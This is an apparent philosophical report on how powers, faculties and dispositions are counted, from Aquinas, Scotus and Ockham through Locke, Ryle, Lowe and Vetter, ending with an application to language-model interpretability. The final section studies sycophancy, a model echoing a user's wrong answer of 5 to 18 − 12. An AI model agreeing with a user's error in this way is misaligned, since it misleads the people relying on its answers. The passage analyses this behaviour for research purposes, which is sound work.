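1. A power is by its nature a power for some act. We therefore learn what a power is from its act, and where acts differ in nature, so do the powers.
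2. Every act belongs to a passive power or an active one. The object of a passive power is what sets it going, as colour sets sight going. The object of an active power is the end it works towards, as full size is the end of growth.
3. An act takes its kind from its starting point or its end. Heating differs from cooling because one proceeds from something hot and leads to heat, and the other proceeds from something cold and leads to cold.
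4. Acts therefore differ in nature as their objects do, and powers differ as their acts and objects do.
5. Only some differences between objects count, however. A difference divides powers if it lies in what the power by its very nature concerns, and not if it is accidental to that.

The fifth step limits the other four. Animals differ in kind when one can reason and another can't, but not when one is brown and another white, because colour is accidental to being an animal. Aquinas treats powers in the same way. The senses by their nature concern qualities that can act on them, and these qualities divide into colour, sound and so on, so sight and hearing are two powers. But being a man or a stone, large or small, a musician or a grammarian, is accidental to a coloured thing. A stone affects sight through its colour, just as a man does, so seeing men and seeing stones do not require separate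 powers.

Black and white are a harder case because they are differences in colour itself. The second of four objections that Aquinas considers is that contraries differ more than anything else, so if objects divide powers, sight should split into a power for white and a power for black. He replies that sight concerns white as a colour, not as white, and black is a colour too. A power that concerned white as such would leave black to another power. He adds that the idea of one contrary in a way includes the other, since they are related as perfect and imperfect.

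The first objection is that an act comes after its power and an object lies outside it, so neither could determine what kind of thing the power is. Aquinas answers that the act comes later in time but first in definition, as a goal comes first in a plan. The third objection is that one thing can be the object of two powers, since we can both know and want the same thing. He replies that each power concerns the thing under a different aspect. This reply also covers the mixed case that Plato's test left open, because two powers that do different things to one cloth concern it under different aspects. Later writers called these aspects the powers' formal objects.

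According to the last objection, colour and sound both fall under a single power, the "common sense" that compares what the different senses perceive. Aquinas grants this and explains that a higher power concerns a more general aspect of its objects, so it can cover objects that belong to different lower powers.

On that reply, colour and sound divide the outer senses but not the common sense, and white and black would divide a power that concerned white as such. We can therefore use objects to count powers only after we have decided how general an aspect each power concerns. For sight, experience helps us decide, because we know that the same people see both black and white and that they see nothing that lacks colour. Without such knowledge, we can use the criterion to say what would make two powers distinct, but not whether they are distinct.

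### Different acts of one power

Aquinas's use of the criterion unites powers at least as often as it divides them. In a later question of the *Summa*, *The intellectual powers*, he considers several supposed pairs of powers. Understanding is grasping a truth, and reasoning is moving from one truth to another. These acts differ, but they are related as rest is to movement, and a thing comes to rest in a place by the same nature that moves it there. He concludes that reason and intellect are one power. Augustine had distinguished a higher reason, which contemplates eternal things, from a lower one, which manages temporal things. Aquinas unites these because we come to know the eternal through the temporal, and the same power that moves through the intermediate steps also reaches the end.

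He also treats the speculative intellect, which considers what is true, and the practical intellect, which directs what it knows towards action, as one power. He argues that whether we act on something we understand is accidental to it, just as being large is accidental to a coloured thing. One objection is that the speculative intellect has truth as its object and the practical intellect has good. Aquinas replies that truth and good include each other, and that the practical intellect still knows truth. But he also holds that intellect and appetite are different powers with different formal objects, and if the overlap of truth and good were enough to unite two powers, it would threaten that division. The two intellects must therefore be one power because both grasp their object as true.

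Aquinas gives a general rule in a reply to an objection that different acts belong to different powers only when the acts cannot be traced back to one principle. He therefore considers it quite normal for one power to have several kinds of act. Philosophers now call such a power multi-track.

Aquinas divides the active intellect from the passive intellect even though they have the same object. The active intellect makes things intelligible by abstracting their general form from particular images, and the passive intellect receives the result. He thinks the power that makes an object actual must be different from the power the object then acts on. The passive intellect also keeps what it receives, so he doesn't count intellectual memory as a third power. He does count memory as a separate power in the senses, because they deal with particular things and the past is always a particular time.

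Aquinas classes conscience as an act, the application of what we know to what we do, although the way it accuses us and urges us on might suggest a special faculty. He reasons that it isn't a power because a person can set it aside, which is impossible with a power. The basic moral principles we apply in acts of conscience belong to what he calls synderesis, which is a habit, a lasting disposition of a power we already have. A distinctive kind of act therefore has at least three possible explanations: a new power, a habit of a known power, or another act of a known power.

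### Many powers in one soul, or one?

Aquinas thought that the soul's powers are distinct from it, as properties that necessarily flow from it, and that having several powers does not divide the soul into pieces. In his *Commentary on the Sentences*, a work on the standard theology textbook of the time, he argues that a power must belong to the same category as its act. This premise rests on the principle that a cause must resemble its immediate effect. Acts such as thinking and seeing are accidents, meaning features of a thing and not the thing itself, so the powers must be accidents too.

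Henry of Ghent, a generation later, rejected the premise. He held that the soul is its powers through its own essence, and that it is several powers because it is related to several acts. The soul that thinks and the soul that wills are therefore one thing with two relations. But we have powers even when we are not using them, and John Duns Scotus objected in his own *Commentary on the Sentences* that on Henry's account they would always have to be active. William of Ockham made a similar point with a thought experiment, which Nena Bobovnik discusses in *Ockham's Flying Soul*. If God created a thinking soul and nothing else, its powers would still exist in full.

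Duns Scotus also thinks that Aquinas's argument confuses two meanings of "potency". It can mean a power, such as fire's power to heat, or the state of not yet being actual, as when an acorn is potentially an oak. A potential oak and an actual oak belong to the same category, but it does not follow that a power belongs to the same category as its act.

Scotus's own view is that the powers are really the same as the soul but formally distinct from it and from one another. A formal distinction holds between features that cannot exist apart but have different definitions, whether or not anyone thinks of them separately. It resembles the relation between the axis and the circumference of Plato's top. Van den Bercken (2015), in *John Duns Scotus in Two Minds About the Powers of the Soul*, points out that Scotus gives two accounts. The first asserts that the soul and its powers are absolutely identical,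 and the second, which made him famous on this subject, adds the formal distinction. Van den Bercken argues that Scotus held to the first throughout his career and added the second as a concession to earlier authorities and fellow Franciscans.

In his *Commentary on the Sentences*, Ockham argues from parsimony that the rational soul, the intellect and the will are the same thing. On his view, thinking and willing are different acts, but the soul does both. We call it "intellect" because it can think and "will" because it can will.

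Ockham still holds that we must posit two distinct powers when a person can perform one act but not another while everything outside the person stays the same. Some people can hear but not see, and others can see but not hear, so sight and hearing are distinct. By the same rule, intellect and will would be distinct if someone could think but not will.

The example is what neuropsychologists now call a double dissociation, and it has similar limits. Someone with ruined eyes cannot see, but may have lost an instrument rather than a power. Chater's prawn and peanut allergies would also satisfy the rule, though they do not reveal two powers of digestion. Still, Ockham's rule has an advantage over Aquinas's criterion, because we can apply it without first deciding what each power is by nature concerned with.

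All of these philosophers agree that thinking differs from willing. They disagree about what in the soul corresponds to the difference: two accidents, two relations, two formally distinct features, or nothing beyond the soul itself. The difference between the acts is consistent with all four answers, so each side needs a further premise, such as Aquinas's principle about causes or Ockham's preference for fewer entities. Even Aquinas, who distinguishes the powers most sharply, holds that the soul they belong to is undivided.

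### Fewer faculties, and no agents

Later writers shortened the list of powers. Many medieval philosophers had recognised several internal senses. The common sense compares what the outer senses report, imagination keeps images, estimation senses danger or usefulness (as when a sheep flees a wolf), and memory recalls the past. Hasse (2014), in *The soul's faculties*, reports that Francisco Suárez, a Spanish philosopher who generally worked in Aquinas's tradition, merged all four into one power, arguing that a single faculty could perform all these functions. Aquinas had used the same form of argument to unite reason with intellect, so he could not object to it here. The dispute is over whether the four acts come from one principle.

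René Descartes went further, according to Hasse, and denied any real distinction between a power and its act, or between the soul and its powers. He used the word "soul" only for the mind, and identified lower powers such as imagination either with the mind or with powers of the body.

In the chapter on power in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke objects more to how people talk about faculties than to how many there are. He accepts that minds and bodies have faculties, if this means only that they are able to do things. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat a faculty as an agent, as people do when they say that the will commands or the understanding obeys. We might as well say that a singing faculty sings and a dancing faculty dances, when it is the person who sings, dances, thinks and chooses.

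The complaint applies more to Plato than to Aquinas. Plato describes one part of the soul forbidding a drink and another demanding it, so each part behaves like an agent, and much of the appeal of his argument from conflict comes from that picture. Aquinas writes that we understand and reason by the same power, which treats the person as the agent.

Locke also thinks that such talk can be mistaken for an explanation. If we ask what digested the meat in our stomachs and are told that the digestive faculty did, we learn only that something in us was able to digest meat. We already knew that, because the meat was digested.

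## Can one power have several kinds of manifestation?

Philosophers today usually call Locke's faculties dispositions or powers. A fragile glass has a disposition to break, even if it never does. Many philosophers still hold, as Aquinas did, that powers differ when their acts differ in kind, but others think one power can produce several kinds of act. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, explains how this disagreement affects what we can infer from behaviour. Suppose a complex system does something that its parts never do elsewhere. If each power has only one kind of manifestation, the new act is a reason to posit a new power, but if a power can have many kinds, the parts may have had the power all along and only now met the conditions for this manifestation.

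In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle introduced the distinction between single-track dispositions, which have one kind of manifestation, and multi-track dispositions, which have many. Hardness is multi-track, because a hard object resists when we press it, makes a sharp sound when we strike it and hurts when we bump into it. Ryle thought that most mental dispositions are also multi-track. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) quotes his description of intelligence as a disposition whose exercises are "indefinitely heterogeneous". Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin may skate slowly, warn others or stay at home. Ryle warned that philosophers who notice that "believe" names a disposition often then assume that a single kind of mental process must correspond to it.

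Manifestations can differ in degree or in kind. A rubber band can stretch by two, three or five centimetres, which is a difference in degree. The philosopher John Heil gives an example of a difference in kind: a ball's round shape disposes it to roll, to leave a hollow in clay and to reflect light in a certain pattern.

One word can name more than one disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that "poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, but can mean poisonous to dogs if dogs are the topic. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but, in ordinary amounts, harmless to humans. Since these are two separate dispositions, they don't show that being poisonous is multi-track.

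### One charge or two powers?

Heil's best-known example is the electron, which repels other electrons and attracts positrons (particles with the opposite charge). His argument is roughly as follows.

1. An electron repels electrons and attracts positrons.
2. The same property of the electron, its charge, is responsible for both.
3. Whether it repels or attracts depends on the other particle.
4. So one disposition can have different kinds of manifestation.

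The conclusion follows only if the charge is itself the disposition. In *Powers*, Lowe, who argues against multi-track powers, asks whether the charge might instead be a separate property that gives the electron its powers. One job can similarly give a manager two powers, the power to hire and the power to fire. Lowe also asks what would make the electron's two dispositions the same power.

1. If one power has two kinds of manifestation, something must make it one power and not two.
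2. Either a single description covers both manifestations, or none does.
3. If one does, the power really has only one kind of manifestation.
4. If none does, we have no good reason to count one power.
5. So every power has only one fundamental kind of manifestation.

For the electron, a single description is available. According to Coulomb's law, the electric force between two charges is

*F* = *kq*₁*q*₂ / *r*²

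where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the charges, *r* is the distance between them and *k* is a constant. A positive force pushes the particles apart and a negative force pulls them together. If an electron has a charge of −1 and a positron a charge of +1, the product is +1 for two electrons and −1 for an electron and a positron. Lowe could therefore accept that the electron has one power, whose only kind of manifestation is to exert a force that obeys Coulomb's law. He and Heil would then agree on the number of powers and disagree only about how to describe what the power does.

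Some evidence for a single power also doesn't depend on finding a suitable description. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a proton. At the same distance, it attracts electrons and repels positrons twice as strongly as a proton does. The two dispositions increase together, which would be a strange coincidence if they were separate powers. This is a problem for Lowe's fourth premise, because we could have found this correlation before anyone knew the law.

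The ball is a harder case because no single law covers rolling, denting clay and reflecting light. If we call them all effects of being round, we describe the property behind the manifestations rather than the manifestations. Reshaping the ball into a cube changes all three, but painting it matt black changes only how it reflects light. Lowe could reasonably count three powers, while Heil could reply that the paint changed only the properties that combine with the shape to produce the reflection.

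Lowe puts the burden of proof on anyone who counts two dispositions as one. In *The Distinction of Powers*, Meyns (2014) instead starts from the principle that any distinction needs a reason, and argues that a difference in kind of manifestation isn't always such a reason. Both demands are reasonable, so without evidence it isn't safe to assume either that there is one power or that there are two.

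The philosopher Neil Williams defends multi-track powers with a dilemma about how finely to divide manifestations into kinds. The rubber band can illustrate this dilemma.

1. Anyone who says that a power has one kind of manifestation must say how broad a kind can be.
2. If each exact length is a kind, the band has one power to stretch by two centimetres, another to stretch by three, and endless others.
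3. If stretching in general is a kind, one power is enough, but it doesn't determine how far the band stretches under a particular pull.
4. So single-track powers are either far too numerous or too unspecific to explain what the band does.

Lowe's best reply is to include a rule in the manifestation. If the band has the power to stretch in proportion to the pull, that one power determines every length. But a defender of multi-track powers can accept the same rule and still call the lengths different manifestations. The dispute is therefore mostly about words when manifestations differ in degree, but it is a real dispute when they differ in kind, as with the ball, because the two sides then count different numbers of powers.

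### Does the rule or the single case come first?

In *Multi-track dispositions*, Vetter (2013) argues that almost every ordinary disposition has infinitely many tracks. She counts a disposition as single-track only if a single conditional statement is true of everything that has the disposition and covers every manifestation.

Suppose one fragile vase breaks under any blow of at least 5 newtons, and a more delicate one breaks under any blow of at least 1 newton. The statement "it would break under any blow of at least 1 newton" is false of the sturdier vase, which survives a blow of 2 newtons. Raising the threshold to 5 newtons makes the statement true of both vases, but it then omits the delicate vase's breaking under a blow of 2 newtons, which is clearly a manifestation of fragility. Every threshold has at least one of these problems, so we need many statements, each about a different force.

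In Vetter's sense, a disposition can have many tracks and still only one kind of manifestation, since the vases do nothing but break. She concludes that we should define a disposition by what a thing can do and leave out its triggers, so that a fragile thing is one that can easily break.

If we keep the conditional statements, we could treat each one as describing a separate disposition, such as the disposition to break under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons. On Vetter's reading, Brian Ellis accepts only these exact dispositions and would treat "fragile" as a convenient label for a group of them, while Alexander Bird also accepts fragility but holds that the exact dispositions are more basic.

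Vetter uses charge to argue that this gets the order wrong. If the exact dispositions came first, an electron would have one disposition to repel another electron at a distance of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, a second to repel it a quarter as strongly at twice that distance, and so on without end. We would then have to ask why infinitely many separate dispositions happen to fit one formula, Coulomb's law. Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Potentiality Chapter 2 (Vetter)*, an outline of part of her later book, adds that one general disposition is preferable to an infinite number that serve the same purpose.

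The law determines the pairs, but a complete list of the pairs would also determine the law, so logic alone doesn't settle which comes first. Philosophers who think that laws only summarise what happens can say that the fit between the pairs needs no further explanation. Ellis and Bird can say this less easily, because they posit powers to explain why things behave as they do. For charge, then, there is a stronger case for putting the law first.

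This does not apply to everything that follows a rule. A printed multiplication table fits a simple formula, but its entries are separate, so erasing 7 × 8 doesn't affect 7 × 9. The entries fit the formula because the person who compiled the table used it. Training could similarly reward a neural network for correct answers until many separate rules of thumb together fit the formula for subtraction. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models is more like the table than the electron in having separate parts, though each heuristic covers many arithmetic problems.

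We also can't use a formula to determine in advance which dispositions belong together. *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* objects that Vetter never says when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of the same one. Mass illustrates the difficulty. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* cites the philosopher D. H. Mellor's observation that mass is multi-track. An object of mass *m* accelerates at *f*/*m* under a force *f*, and it attracts another mass *m*′ at a distance *r* with a force proportional to *mm*′/*r*². Resisting a push and attracting a planet look unrelated, and Newton's theory doesn't explain why the same *m* appears in both formulas. Experiments showed that it does, and Einstein built his theory of gravity on that result. So physicists had good reason to connect the two dispositions, but they could not have found that reason by comparing the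 manifestations.

Azzano (2023), in *Individuating Powers*, takes from Lowe a more general objection to identifying powers by their manifestations. If every property is a power, then a power's manifestation is also a power, which we must identify by its own manifestation. The explanation then never ends or is circular. Bird replies that each power's place in the whole pattern of powers and manifestations identifies it. Suppose that power A has B as its manifestation, B has C, and C has itself. Only C is its own manifestation and only A is not the manifestation of anything, so each of the three has a unique place. If A and B were each other's manifestations, we could swap them without changing the pattern, so we could not use it to distinguish them. Azzano thinks the circularity is less damaging than Lowe supposed. The objection hardly affects the study of language models, because we can describe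 a model's output as the number 5 without mentioning any power.

### From powers to their causal bases

Even if we knew how many powers a thing has, we would not know how many parts or properties are responsible for them. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is no more informative than Locke's digestive faculty. A better explanation would mention the chemistry of opium. Philosophers call the property responsible for a disposition its causal basis. In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye compare a disposition to a role and its basis to whatever fills the role.

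Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argue that every disposition has a causal basis and is distinct from it. They define a basis as a property that, together with the right trigger, is causally sufficient for the manifestation (or for the relevant chance of it). One of their arguments for the distinction is that the same disposition can have different bases in different things. Some objects are fragile because their atoms are arranged irregularly, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. If fragility were identical to each of these properties, the two properties would be identical to each other, which they are not.

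Different dispositions can also share a basis. Metals conduct electricity and are opaque because their free electrons carry current and block visible light. Conductivity and opacity are still different dispositions, since salt water conducts electricity but is transparent, and wood is opaque but hardly conducts. Dispositions therefore can't all be identical to their bases.

How much the two dispositions, conductivity and opacity, share depends on how precisely we describe their basis. Very pure copper can conduct more than a hundred times better near absolute zero than at room temperature, because atomic vibrations no longer impede its electrons, but it is just as opaque. The two dispositions share a basis if we describe it as the presence of free electrons, but they share only part of it if we include how easily those electrons move through the metal. Researchers face the same choice when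 they decide whether two behaviours that use different neurons in the same MLP block share a part.

Some philosophers deny that dispositions and their bases are distinct. David Armstrong defined a disposition as whatever plays a certain causal role, and therefore identified it with the basis that in fact plays that role. Stephen Mumford makes the weaker claim that each instance of a disposition is identical to an instance of its basis. A particular glass's fragility is its atomic structure, but fragility in general is not identical to any one structure, because fragile things can have different bases. On his view, a copper wire's conductivity and its opacity might be a single instance of a single property, even though conductivity and opacity are different dispositions. Elizabeth Prior objected that it is unclear what an "instance" is if one instance can belong to two properties.

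Prior and Frank Jackson preferred to say that a disposition is the property of having some basis or other that causes the relevant behaviour. This allows for both fragile objects with different bases and metals with a shared one. It has the awkward consequence, which Prior and colleagues accept, that the basis alone causes the behaviour and the disposition has no causal role.

These cases also show that we can't answer Lowe by saying that two manifestations belong to one power whenever they have the same basis. Conductivity and opacity can have the same basis in a metal without being one power, and fragility can be one disposition despite having different bases in different things. *Powerful properties and the causal basis of dispositions* argues that whenever an object has a multi-track disposition, some property of the object helps to cause all the disposition's manifestations. A shared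 basis is evidence that two manifestations are related, but we can't infer the number of powers from the number of bases, or the reverse.

### Is "one behaviour, one mechanism" true by definition?

Philosophers of science often hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. The muscle that squeezes the blood out is central to the pumping, while the sound comes mostly from the valves as they close. On this view, we can't say which parts of the heart belong to a mechanism until we decide what we want to explain.

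If we define the mechanism for a behaviour as everything that contributes to it, then each behaviour has exactly one mechanism. But we can't use this definition to work out how many mechanisms there are, because different behaviours may have the same one, just as "the owner of the house" and "the owner of the car" may refer to the same person. For example, the mechanism for copying common words and the mechanism for copying rare words may consist of the same parts doing the same thing. The definition also allows the mechanism for one behaviour to contain two independent routes to the same answer, or to work differently on different inputs.

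In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, the philosopher Carl Craver discusses a more demanding way of matching phenomena to mechanisms. On this approach, researchers should split a supposed phenomenon if they find two mechanisms behind it, and lump two supposed phenomena together if they find one mechanism behind both. Psychologists made a split of this kind when patients such as HM and KF led them to treat short-term memory and long-term learning separately.

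If researchers always follow this advice, they will end up with one mechanism for each phenomenon. The match isn't trivial, because they need evidence to decide which phenomena to split and which to lump together. But it isn't evidence that behaviours and mechanisms naturally correspond, since the researchers redefined the behaviours to fit the mechanisms. A new division of behaviours is better supported if it also predicts something they didn't use to make it, such as which behaviours will fail together under a new kind of damage.

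Following this advice also involves some convention. Craver finds that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type is partly conventional, because the answer depends on how much detail researchers consider relevant. For example, two attention heads that copy words in the same way are one kind of mechanism if we care about the computation, but two mechanisms if we want to know which head to remove.

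### Applying the distinctions to agreement

None of these philosophers discusses sycophancy in language models, so the following application of their ideas is this report's own. It concerns a model that repeats a user's answer to 18 − 12, whether the user has said 6 (genuine agreement) or 5 (sycophantic agreement).

Both replies fit the rule "repeat the user's number", so Lowe could allow that they come from a single power with a single kind of manifestation. But the multiplication table shows that outputs can fit a rule that nothing inside the system follows. A better test is whether the two dispositions strengthen and weaken together, as the electron's do. Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that the two kinds of agreement mostly do not. This favours two capacities, though less clearly than the evidence from charge favours a single power.

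Two capacities could still share much of their basis. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, so both may depend on the same early components, much as conductivity and opacity depend on the same electrons in copper. Whether "agreement" has one mechanism then depends on what we want to explain. We have reason to group the two kinds if we want to know how the model detects that a reply matches the user's claim, but to separate them if we want to know why it repeats a mistake.

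It may also be wrong to group the replies by whether they agree with the user. Suppose a third user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model answers 6. This correction and the genuine agreement could both come from the capacity to subtract. The user's number would determine whether the answer counts as agreement or correction, just as another particle's charge determines whether an electron attracts or repels it. Researchers could test this by impairing the model's ability to subtract. If both kinds of reply depend on that ability, both should become less frequent. If only the corrections disappear, the model may have been repeating the user's number all along, or it may have started to do so only after the damage.
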